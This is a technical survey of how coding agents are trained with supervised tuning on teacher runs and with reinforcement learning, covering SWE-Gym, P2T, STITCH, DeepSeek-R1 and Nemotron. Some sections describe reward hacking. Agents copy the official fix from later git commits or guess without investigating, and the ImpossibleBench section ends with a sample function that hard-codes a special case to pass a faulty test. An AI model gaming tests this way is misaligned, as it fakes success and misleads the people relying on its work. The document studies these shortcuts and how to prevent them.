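Ordinary masking leaves the agent's mistakes in the loss, so the student learns to imitate them. A 2026 method called SWE-Lego also masks any agent output that led to a tool error. The student still sees the faulty call and the error message when it learns the correction, but it isn't trained to copy the call. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that this raised scores by at most one percentage point over ordinary masking in its experiments.

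After masking, training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on much longer examples. SWE-Gym's runs average 19 turns and about 19,000 tokens, and runs in later work are often longer. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had to extend their models' context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the chat versions of Llama 2 on 1,866 runs, mostly by GPT-4, in six environments, including a household game, an online shop, a database and a command line. The runs were short, averaging about five turns. Untuned Llama 2 had been far behind GPT-3.5 on agent tasks, but the tuned 70-billion-parameter version roughly matched GPT-3.5 on six kinds of task that were not in its training data.

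The training mix that worked best on unfamiliar tasks gave agent runs a weight of 20% and ordinary conversations 80%. Training on agent runs alone did worse. The tuned models also made far fewer basic errors, such as malformed actions, repeated output and refusals. Zeng and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 already had the ability and that tuning made it usable. They tested short tasks, where a few formatting errors can ruin the whole attempt, so their results are weaker evidence about repairing a large codebase.

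SWE-Gym applied the method to real repositories. Pan and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%, and performance was still improving as runs were added, up to the full set. SWE-smith trained the same starting model on 5,016 runs in the SWE-agent harness and raised its score from 6.8% to 40.2%.

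When Yang and colleagues used only 500 runs, their model scored 28.2%, still well above SWE-Gym's 20.6%. The planted bugs may not explain the gap, since the harnesses also differed. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained on each dataset with the same recipe and found SWE-smith slightly worse, although it has about 20 times as many tasks. It also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on a large collection of real tasks and raised its score from 22.0% to 64.0%.

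### Many runs without execution, then a few with it

Installing old software is the main obstacle to collecting more runs. Ludwig and colleagues avoided it for most of their data by not letting the teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, run any code. In this first stage, called SWE-ZERO, the teacher could search, read and edit files but could not use Python, run tests or install packages, so one generic environment worked for every repository.

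The teacher often tried to run code anyway, and a filter removed the 35% of runs in which it did. Filtering also removed runs that changed no code, edited test files, or had three or more failed edits. This left 300,000 runs on 150,000 pull requests. None of these runs had passed a test. The second stage, SWE-HERO, added about 13,000 runs in which the teacher could execute code.

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct scored 57.5% after the first stage and 62.2% after the second. A copy that skipped the first stage scored 55.7%. Although all the training runs were in Python, the first stage helped much more on a benchmark in other programming languages. The model scored 44.1% there with the first stage and 30.8% without it.

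Reading code is evidently a large part of the work, since the finished SWE-HERO model solved 57.7% of SWE-bench Verified even when it could not execute anything. But the two-stage model trained on more than 20 times as many runs as the copy that skipped the first stage. The comparison therefore shows that adding unexecuted runs helps, but not that they are as good as the same number of executed ones.

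### Fewer runs, chosen by their steps

A run can pass the tests after a lot of wasted work. *From Patches to Trajectories* examined passing runs from the same teacher and found that 7.6% used all 100 permitted steps without finishing normally, and that 6.8% of file views showed only text the agent had already seen. Three methods from 2026 are meant to give the student better steps to imitate.

The CodeArts Model Team (2026) presents STITCH, a method for choosing which parts of recorded runs to train on, in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*. A simple statistical model first discards runs that look unpromising, using features such as the share of successful tool calls and the number of tokens. A language model then splits each remaining run into segments, such as finding the fault or testing a fix, and scores each from 1 to 10. Only text that it rates as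 valuable counts towards the loss, so a good segment can be used even if the rest of the run was poor. After tuning on 752 Python runs, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct rose from 26.6% to 43.4% in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 34.4% after selecting runs by the ordinary method.

P2T, the method in *From Patches to Trajectories*, uses the known fix for each issue. A language model works backwards from the fix to the facts that a developer would have had to discover first, and notes which facts depend on others. The teacher then attempts the task without seeing the fix. After each step t, let U_t be the facts established so far and A_t those that the agent could legitimately establish next. The step's progress is

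$$\mathrm{Prog}_t = \frac{|U_t \setminus U_{t-1}|}{\max(|A_{t-1}|,\,1)}$$

if every newly established fact was in A_{t−1}, and 0 otherwise. In the `kernS` task, two facts might be available at the start: the test fails because of a variable without a value, and the function sets `kern` only inside the `if` block. Printing the function establishes one of the two and scores ½. Editing the right line immediately scores 0, because nothing the agent has seen yet justifies the edit.

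P2T builds each run in stretches of ten steps. It generates several versions of each stretch and chooses the shortest one that makes enough progress. In each version, it may replace one step to steer the agent towards the next fact, but the new step may mention only files and functions that have already appeared in the run. The finished run must pass the tests.

When tuned on about 1,800 of these runs, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct scored 50.4% in OpenHands, compared with 39.6% when tuned on passing runs selected in the usual way. The P2T model was also about 15% cheaper to run because it finished in fewer steps.

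In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) score the structure of a run without using a language model. A run scores well if the agent works on a shrinking set of files, does what it has just said it would do, and changes its approach after an error. It also scores higher if the first successful edit comes between 20% and 50% of the way through. Runs that pass can still differ in quality. On the same bug in Pygments, a library that colours source code, one passing run took 36 steps, while another took 73 and repeatedly had to interrupt stuck commands.

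Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on different sets of 1,024 passing runs and tested them in OpenHands:

| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest structural scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Highest structural scores | 27.6% |
| Highest scores from GPT-4o as a judge | 28.4% |

They trained only one model per set, and a score of about 26% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points. The structural method beat random selection by 14 tasks, which is suggestive at best. The 29-task gap between training on the highest- and lowest-scoring runs is more convincing. It also suggests that training on a thousand passing but badly conducted runs can be worse than no further training. GPT-4o's small lead over the structural score is well within the noise, and using it to judge the 38,382 eligible runs would cost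 about $2,750. Computing the structural score for all 258,134 runs takes a few hours of ordinary processor time.

### Quantity or selection

The methods' results on SWE-bench Verified, each with one attempt per task, are:

| Method | Starting model | Runs | Harness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 491 | OpenHands | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| SWE-smith | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 5,016 | SWE-agent | 6.8% | 40.2% |
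| P2T | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | about 1,800 | OpenHands | 7.0% | 50.4% |
| SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | about 313,000 | OpenHands | 7.0% | 62.2% |
| SWE-Next | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 3,693 | OpenHands variant | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| SWE-Next | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 3,693 | OpenHands variant | 4.0% | 30.0% |
| STITCH | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | 752 | mini-SWE-agent | 26.6% | 43.4% |
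| Structural scoring | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | 1,024 | OpenHands | 24.4% | 27.6% |

The starting scores for P2T and SWE-HERO come from Pan and colleagues' test of the same model. The rows differ in their teachers as well as in selection, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of selection. SWE-Gym used models from 2024 as teachers, while SWE-Next used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

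SWE-Next's 7-billion-parameter student scored 17.4%, compared with 14.4% for the same model trained on R2E-Gym, an earlier dataset with runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Liang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher for both datasets and trained on 400 runs from each, the model scored 8.2% with SWE-Next and 7.8% with R2E-Gym, a difference of two tasks. They conclude that SWE-Next's advantage does not come from a stronger teacher, but a two-task lead is too small to support that. Most of the original three-point gap may well have come from SWE-Next's newer teachers.

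The last two rows start from the same model and use similar numbers of runs, but their results differ by almost 16 points. The way runs were selected can't explain most of this gap, since even ordinary filtering reached 34.4% in the STITCH experiments. Li and colleagues used LoRA and excluded runs longer than 32,768 tokens, while the CodeArts team trained on sequences of up to 81,920 tokens. A developer with disappointing results should check the length limit and the training method before building a more elaborate filter.

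P2T allows a cleaner comparison because it also trained on a random subset of its runs, as large as the set kept by ordinary filtering. The 32-billion-parameter model then scored 42.4%, only 2.8 points higher than with ordinary filtering. Adding the remaining runs, many of them on tasks the teacher had failed to solve unaided, raised the score another 8.0 points. Ordinary filtering had excluded 70.2% of the tasks because the teacher never produced a passing solution for them. Using P2T's extra computation to make four times as many ordinary attempts still gave a lower score than P2T.

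More data therefore helps most when it covers tasks that were missing before. Otherwise, the benefit of adding data declines. In SWE-ZERO, Ludwig and colleagues increased the number of pull requests from 4,000 to 150,000, and a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 42.1% to 49.1%, with the fastest gains before 32,000 pull requests. A group that can collect only a thousand runs has good reason to choose them carefully, but careful selection has not removed the need for larger collections.

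Neither approach helps much when the model is already a strong agent. STITCH raised the 230-billion-parameter MiniMax M2.5 from 73.8% to 75.8%, while training on ordinary passing runs lowered it to 72.8%. The 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 rose from 66.8% to 68.4% with STITCH and fell to 64.8% with ordinary runs. The CodeArts team suggests that such models are already close to the highest score they can reach on this benchmark. Their developers may also have already trained them on better runs than the new ones.

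### What to do with failed runs

AgentTuning gave early evidence for keeping only successful runs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered runs scored 1.96 overall on the kinds of task in its training data, compared with 1.34 for one trained on unfiltered runs. On unfamiliar tasks, the scores were 0.65 and 0.47. Only about 5% of the original instructions led to a run that Zeng and colleagues kept.

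Ludwig and colleagues nevertheless kept failed runs in the SWE-HERO stage because they had few executed runs. They still removed runs with no code changes, too many steps or repeated tool errors. Their high scores show that a useful dataset can contain failures. But they didn't train a second model on only the successful runs, so it's unclear whether the failures helped, hurt or made no difference.

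The value of a failed run probably depends on why it failed. Liang and colleagues sorted their teacher models' failed runs and found that in 75.7% of them the agent produced a patch that still failed at least one target test, usually after identifying the right part of the program. In another 8.7%, the agent fixed only part of the fault or looked in the wrong place. In most of these runs, the search and diagnosis could still be worth imitating, but the final edit and the closing claim of success would not be. STITCH tries to separate the useful steps from the others by selecting segments of runs.

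Failed runs can also help train a model to estimate whether a run solved its task. Pan and colleagues trained a separate model for this on equal numbers of successful and failed runs. Using it to choose among 16 attempts per task by their tuned agent raised the score from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of the tasks, so the model still missed many correct solutions.

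### Base model or tuned model

Most of these projects start from a model that already follows instructions. Zeng and colleagues chose the chat version of Llama 2 for that reason, and the Qwen models above are also official tuned versions. This makes sense with 491 runs to train on, because the model can already respond to requests and only has to learn how to use the tools.

A base model trained on thousands of runs can do nearly as well as a tuned one. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B base model on about 18,500 passing runs and reached 53.0% in SWE-agent. Ludwig and colleagues' comparison model, which started from the tuned coding version and trained on about 13,000 executed runs, reached 55.7% in OpenHands. The teachers and harnesses differ, so the 2.7-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of starting from a tuned model, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely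 with this much data. A proper test would train the base and tuned versions of one model on the same runs, at several dataset sizes.

A tuned model also comes with a chat template, safety training and conversational skills, but training it on runs in a different format may damage these. A base model has fewer learned behaviors to overwrite, but the developer has to supply everything the finished assistant needs.

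### Agent data in mid-training

Some developers add agent data earlier, in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses large amounts of selected text. daVinci-Dev used two sources. The first was 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests, each rearranged to resemble a developer's work, with the issue first if there was one, then the full text of the files involved, then the edits in order. The second was 3.1 billion tokens from about 74,000 real runs by GLM-4.6, three quarters of which had failed their tests.

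The rearranged pull requests are easy to produce because nobody has to install or run the software. The program picks the files based on what the pull request changed, so unlike real work, the examples never include a search that leads to the wrong file. Only the recorded runs contain real test failures and the agent's reactions to them.

The researchers compared several combinations, starting from Qwen2.5 base models and testing in SWE-agent:

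| Mid-training data | Final tuning | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | SWE-smith runs | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| Pull requests | SWE-smith runs | 39.5% | 46.4% |
| None | Passing GLM-4.6 runs | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Pull requests | Passing GLM-4.6 runs | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| Pull requests and all runs | Passing GLM-4.6 runs | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| All runs | None | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| Python pull requests and all runs | None | 49.9% | 54.8% |

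Mid-training on pull requests added 8.4 points to the larger model's score when the final tuning used runs from SWE-smith, but only 1.6 when it used the larger GLM-4.6 collection. Switching from the SWE-smith runs to the better GLM-4.6 runs made much more difference, raising the smaller model's score by 18.2 points without mid-training.

The full mid-training stage used 73.1 billion tokens and raised the smaller model's score by 3.1 points and the larger model's by 1.9, while the passing runs for the final stage contained only 0.7 billion tokens. A small group would gain more for the same effort by collecting more good runs. A company that is already training a base model can include the mid-training data at little extra cost, and doing so may also improve the model's general coding ability. A mix of Python pull requests and runs raised the 32-billion-parameter base model's HumanEval score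 from 58.2% to 81.4%, although part of that gain could come from cleaner output.

The last two rows of the table show that a model can learn to operate the harness without a separate tuning stage. Agent data at this stage makes the distinction between base and tuned models less clear, as instruction data in pretraining does.

### Loops and inherited habits

Pan and colleagues counted a run as stuck in a loop if the agent took the same action three times in a row. Their 32-billion-parameter model got stuck on 29.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before tuning and 23.8% after. The 7-billion-parameter model improved more, from 39.6% to 21.0%. Training on successful runs therefore reduces looping but leaves a lot of it. Developers can count repeated commands and repeated views of the same text in both the recorded runs used for training and the tuned model's own runs.

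Student models also copy how their teachers work. Li and colleagues' highest-scoring training runs averaged 34 steps, and the lowest-scoring averaged 53. On new tasks, students trained on the highest-scoring runs took 51 steps, and those trained on the lowest-scoring runs took 63. Training mostly on long runs thus makes an agent slower and more expensive even when it solves the task. Ludwig and colleagues expect that their models also inherited systematic errors from Qwen3-Coder-480B. Training on two teachers that work differently might make such errors less uniform, but it would not remove the errors both teachers share.

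Adding a model's own successful runs to its teacher's does not necessarily improve training. Pan and colleagues had their tuned model attempt the SWE-Gym tasks, collected 868 successes, and trained the original model on these and the 491 teacher runs. This model solved 8.7% of tasks on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 15.3% for the model trained on teacher runs alone. They suggest that a better training method or a stronger starting model might make self-training effective. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks is the obvious method to try.

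### Dependence on one harness

Most of these scores come from the same harness that recorded the training runs, or a close variant. Li and colleagues used the same version of OpenHands for both. This is a fair way to compare datasets, but it does not show how well the training carries over to another harness.

The best available evidence comes from the CodeArts team's tests of MiniMax M2.5 on 128 Java tasks. STITCH raised the score from 22.7% to 27.3% in one harness and from 37.5% to 43.8% in another, gains of only six and eight tasks. Changing the harness made a much larger difference than the tuning. The team suggests that the better harness uses a tool-call format the model had already learned well in earlier training.

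If a model makes fewer valid tool calls when it attempts the same tasks in another harness, that suggests it depends on the harness used in training. If the calls remain valid but the score falls, the cause may be the new harness's tools or the way it displays results. Developers who know which harness their model will run in should record at least some of the training examples there.

### Shortcuts that skip investigation

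A teacher can sometimes pass the tests without finding the fault, by copying the official fix from later commits in the repository's history. A student trained on such a run learns to look for the solution in the history, which is useless for a bug nobody has fixed. Ludwig and colleagues therefore deleted all commits, branches and tags from after the start of each task. In its tests, the CodeArts team either prevented agents from using `git log` and `git show` or marked an otherwise successful run as a failure if they did.

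The same shortcut can inflate benchmark scores. In Ludwig and colleagues' comparison of open coding agents, most of the rival scores came with no statement of whether the agents could read later commits, so small differences in the ranking are hard to interpret.

Using the known fix to improve training runs creates another shortcut. A teacher that has seen the fix may go straight to the correct file and state the cause before reading any code. The student has no access to the fix, so it learns from such runs to guess confidently. Removing P2T's check against unsupported steps lowered the 32-billion-parameter student's score from 50.4% to 43.2%.

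These shortcuts are visible in the record of a run even when the tests pass. The agent edits a file it has never opened, names a function that has not appeared in any result, or states the cause of a bug before any output supports it. A program can catch the first two by comparing each action with the earlier results. To catch the third, a person or another model has to read the record, because a lucky guess will still look like a success to a reviewer who checks only the final patch.

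## Adding reinforcement learning after tuning

A model tuned on recorded runs learns to copy a teacher's actions, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts at the tasks. In InstructGPT's version of reinforcement learning, a model trained on people's rankings scored the outputs. For code and mathematics, developers usually replace that scoring model with a verifier and call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

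### From copying to trying

Given a task x, the model produces an output y, and the verifier gives it a reward r(y), usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training follows the gradient of the average reward:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last factor also appears in supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of a given output. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the output itself, and the reward determines how strongly the update reinforces it. For an agent run, y is everything the model wrote, and tool results remain masked.

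A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. Attempt i gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of attempts. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each of those has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, with a limit on how far it can move the model at once.

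### Why a model needs some successes to start with

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. Suppose a repair takes three tool calls and a base model writes a valid call 1% of the time. It makes all three correctly once in a million attempts, even if it could otherwise fix the bug. If supervised tuning raises the rate of valid calls to 95%, the model makes all three correctly in 86% of attempts. If one in five of those attempts contains a correct fix, about 17% of all attempts pass, and a group of 16 has a 95% chance of including at least one success.

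The main argument for tuning first is that a base model may succeed too rarely for reinforcement learning to work. Five of the six base models that Yu and colleagues ran on SWE-bench Verified solved nothing, so reinforcement learning on those tasks would have had almost no successes to reinforce. Penalizing malformed calls doesn't help when every attempt gets the same penalty, because the advantages are still zero.

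Tasks that are too easy are equally useless, since 16 successes also give no advantage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on a 550-billion-parameter open model, describes a competitive-programming model trained for that project. NVIDIA removed every problem that this model had solved in all eight attempts. Only about 3,500 problems remained, but training on them raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, by 2.4 points.

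### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reinforcement learning can work without a supervised stage when the base model already succeeds often enough. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The company skipped supervised tuning because it suspected that human-written reasoning might keep the model from finding better methods.

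The prompt instructed the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate tags. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the correct format. Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work without having been given examples of how to do so.

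Mathematics was an easy place to start because the model had to write only one response, without tool calls, and a simple rule could check the final number. If the model had a 15.6% chance of solving each AIME problem, 93% of groups of 16 responses would contain a correct answer. The base model may also have already had some relevant training. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models and a significant amount of worked reasoning.

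An agent run has many more places to fail, and each attempt takes longer. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a later NVIDIA report, allowed up to two hours per attempt when training on agent tasks. DeepSeek said it used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluations took a long time. A single reward at the end also doesn't show which of a hundred actions helped. If the agent finds the right file and then writes a bad fix, training makes the good search less likely too.

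R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built the final R1 in several stages, beginning with supervised tuning on thousands of examples. The table shows the scores after each stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

| Version | Latest training stage | IFEval | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | Aider-Polyglot |
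|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 46.6% | 77.9% | 43.2% | 12.2% |
| Dev1 | Supervised, a few thousand examples | 71.7% | 59.0% | 39.6% | 6.7% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0% | 74.0% | 44.6% | 25.6% |
| Dev3 | Supervised, broad data | 78.1% | 78.1% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning, broad data | 83.3% | 79.8% | 49.2% | 53.3% |

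R1-Zero's 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified does not necessarily contradict the cold-start argument. R1's score comes from the Agentless harness, and R1-Zero's presumably does too. Agentless prompts the model for one answer at a time, which is much closer to answering a mathematics question than to running an open-ended agent loop.

### SWE-RL

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided the overhead of running software by not executing any code during training. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct an issue and the full text of the relevant files, and asked it to reason and then write an edit. The reward was −1 if the edit had the wrong format. Otherwise it ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how closely the edit's text matched the fix developers had accepted.

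For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the same model with SFT on worked solutions that Llama had generated from the same source data, plus general coding and conversation examples. They tested all three versions on SWE-bench Verified, supplying the correct files and allowing one attempt per task. They also tested on MATH, a set of competition problems, scoring the results once with a required answer format and once more leniently.

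| Version | Edits in the right format | Tasks repaired | MATH, strict format | MATH, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2% | 5.4% | 63.2% | 70.9% |
| After further SFT | 96.2% | 29.6% | 54.0% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% | 73.7% | 73.7% |

The model learned the format almost perfectly with both methods. If each attempt had a 12.2% chance of producing a well-formed edit, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one 88% of the time, which is enough for reinforcement learning to start. The original model was already instruction-tuned, though not on this edit format.

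The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 26 more of the 500 tasks than the SFT version. Wei and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning generalises better, because the SFT version got worse on average at tasks outside software repair. The MATH scores support this less than they seem to, because the SFT version lost nine points under strict scoring but gained slightly under lenient scoring, so it had mostly stopped presenting its answers in the required form. However, on a stricter version of HumanEval, the SFT version lost three points while the reinforcement learning version gained almost four.

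The researchers also tried an all-or-nothing reward, which gave 1 only for an exact copy of the developers' fix. The average reward stayed near zero throughout training, and the model learned less about repairing code. This is the cold-start problem again, although the model could now write valid edits. The similarity reward gave partial credit that the model could learn from. But the similarity reward also penalises a correct fix that looks different from the original, which a reward based on tests would not.

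With a complete harness, the model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The paper calls this pass@1, but the harness generated 500 patches per task and used tests to choose one. With 20 patches per task, the score was 33.6%.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra, stage by stage

Large developers now combine supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and a further stage that merges several specialised models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives scores for each stage.

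NVIDIA began with supervised tuning on a wide mix of data, including agent runs by two other models in four harnesses. It filtered out runs with unwanted habits, such as editing without ever running a test. It then trained the model with RLVR on all kinds of tasks at once, from mathematics to terminal use, with 16 attempts per prompt.

As NVIDIA added more kinds of task, each kind contributed fewer examples to a batch, which weakened its training signal. The company therefore trained more than ten specialised teacher models. The software-engineering teacher went through supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning on single steps, and finally reinforcement learning on complete runs of up to 200 turns, with the reward based on hidden tests.

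The final reward could reinforce bad behaviour along the way, so NVIDIA penalised the specific tokens of malformed tool calls and ignored runs that hit the time or turn limit. It also deleted later commits from the repository and blocked commands that could download them, to prevent the model from copying the official fix. This precaution matters even more in reinforcement learning than it does for recorded runs, because copying the fix once would earn the full reward and make the model more likely to cheat again.

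The last stage, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, moves the teachers' abilities into one student model. The student writes its own response, and the teacher for that kind of task scores each token. With s_t for the text so far and y_t for the student's next token, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10, and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is −2.30. The student thus gets a signal at every token, where a test suite would give it one for the whole run. NVIDIA did two rounds:

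| Benchmark | Supervised tuning | RLVR | Distillation, round 1 | Round 2 | Specialised teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 65.8% | 70.1% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34.5% | 44.5% | 50.8% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.5% | 87.4% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 92.4% |
| IFBench, checkable constraints | 62.3% | 78.4% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 19.7% | 25.6% | 25.9% | 26.7% | 32.1% |

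Most of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified came from supervised tuning, which raised the base model's score from 0 to 63.5%. Mixed RLVR then added only about 12 of the 500 tasks, which is close to the noise. It helped far more with terminal work and with constraints.

The distillation columns also include some supervised tuning. Before the first round, NVIDIA briefly tuned the student on data like that used to train the teachers, because some teachers came from different training pipelines and gave poor guidance on the student's usual outputs. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the student started at 31.0% and reached 44.4% with this warm-up, but only 33.0% without it. The warm-up helped similarly on office tasks but barely helped on Humanity's Last Exam. So on search and office tasks, the student needed examples of the right behaviour before it could learn much from its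 own attempts, even with a teacher scoring every token.

Other 2026 pipelines are similar. *GLM-5* (2026) describes supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks and then on general behaviour. A final distillation step recovers skills that the later stages weakened. Nemotron 3.5 Super went through a two-stage distillation, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that some scores peaked within a few updates and then fell. NVIDIA therefore trained first mainly on the skills that peaked early, then held those steady while it worked on those that improved more slowly.

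These reports are detailed, but outsiders can't easily repeat the work. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* warns that the public version does not fully reproduce the reinforcement learning stage.

### New abilities or better odds

Reinforcement learning improves a model's first attempts, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the original models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

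Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. If each update uses eight attempts per problem, at least one attempt succeeds 94% of the time for A and 8% of the time for B. Training may end with the model always solving A and never solving B. In that case, its average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 50%, while its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

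To check whether the base model was getting correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. They found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. They also found that the base model already gave high probability to the trained model's responses. The results for code followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. However, the coding experiments started from models that had already been through supervised tuning, so they show the effect of adding RLVR to a tuned model.

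A 7-billion-parameter model given supervised training on R1's written reasoning did better than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. This suggests that copying a stronger teacher can add abilities, while reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more reliable. Nathan Lambert had earlier come to nearly the opposite conclusion, treating reinforcement learning as the best evidence that post-training is more than superficial.

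Later work is divided. Yu and colleagues cite *The Invisible Leash*, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, which found that when a model gets many attempts at a problem, RLVR loses more correct solutions than it gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, which usually moves from easier tasks to harder ones, can give a model abilities its base model lacks. This could plausibly help with problem B, since practice on related problems might raise the model's success rate on B from 1% to 20% before training reaches it.

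The Nemotron results fit the narrower view in one respect. Training on a model's own outputs can only reinforce what it sometimes writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, distillation closed only 17% of the gap between student and teacher. According to NVIDIA, this was because the teacher had learned from another model's solutions, and the student rarely produced anything similar for the teacher to score.

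The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. For a user without a verifier, raising the probability of a correct solution from one in a thousand to one in two is a real gain, even if the model could already produce one.

It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning lets coding agents solve problems that they could not solve before. Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might make this possible. Comparing a finished agent with its base model mostly measures whether the model can operate the harness. A more useful test would compare one agent after supervised tuning and again after reinforcement learning, in the same harness, with one attempt per problem and with a few hundred.

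### Effects on following instructions

A reward based only on the final answer does not measure whether the model followed the user's other instructions. Training could make a model better at mathematics but less reliable at following a required format or length, for the same reason that tuning on new tasks can weaken old skills.

This did not happen in the reasoning stage of R1. Between Dev1 and Dev2, its AIME score rose by 15 points and its IFEval score by 0.3. R1-Zero's IFEval score of 46.6% is low, but DeepSeek did not report the base model's score, so this is not evidence of a loss. In SWE-RL, the model got better at following the required answer format in mathematics, although it had trained only on repairing code. These are only two projects, and both rewarded correct formatting of some kind during training.

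The obvious remedy is to include the constraints in the reward. Take the earlier request for a function that merges two dictionaries without modifying either input, with a reply of code only. A suitable reward is

$$r = r_{\text{tests}} \times r_{\text{inputs unchanged}} \times r_{\text{code only}}$$

where each factor is 1 or 0. A correct function that modifies its input now earns nothing. But if the model rarely meets all three conditions at once, it is back at a cold start, so developers may need to begin with fewer constraints or give partial credit.

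NVIDIA's RLVR stage included instruction-following tasks, and the score on IFBench, a successor to IFEval with different constraints, rose from 62.3% to 78.4%. NVIDIA trained the specialised teacher, which reached 83.0%, on strict formats and on instructions that changed mid-conversation. Programs checked some of the teacher's responses and a language model judged others. NVIDIA also mixed in training on human preferences so that the model would not learn to satisfy the checks while giving less useful answers.

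These scores are good evidence that such training works on constraints of this kind. They don't show how much of the gain came from the instruction-following tasks, because the model trained on all the other tasks at the same time. DeepSeek's last stage also raised the IFEval score by five points with a broad mix of tasks.

### When the tests contradict the instructions

A model trained to pass tests gets no reward for stopping to report that a test is wrong. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what coding agents do when tests are wrong. They altered tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that no honest solution could pass. Some tasks had one wrong expected value, and others had two tests that contradicted each other. The main instructions told the agents to follow the written specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the specification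 and tests conflicted, so any pass counted as cheating.

Suppose the specification asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, and a faulty test insists that 7 is not prime. A dishonest solution adds a special case:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 7:
        return False
    return n > 1 and all(n % d for d in range(2, n))
```

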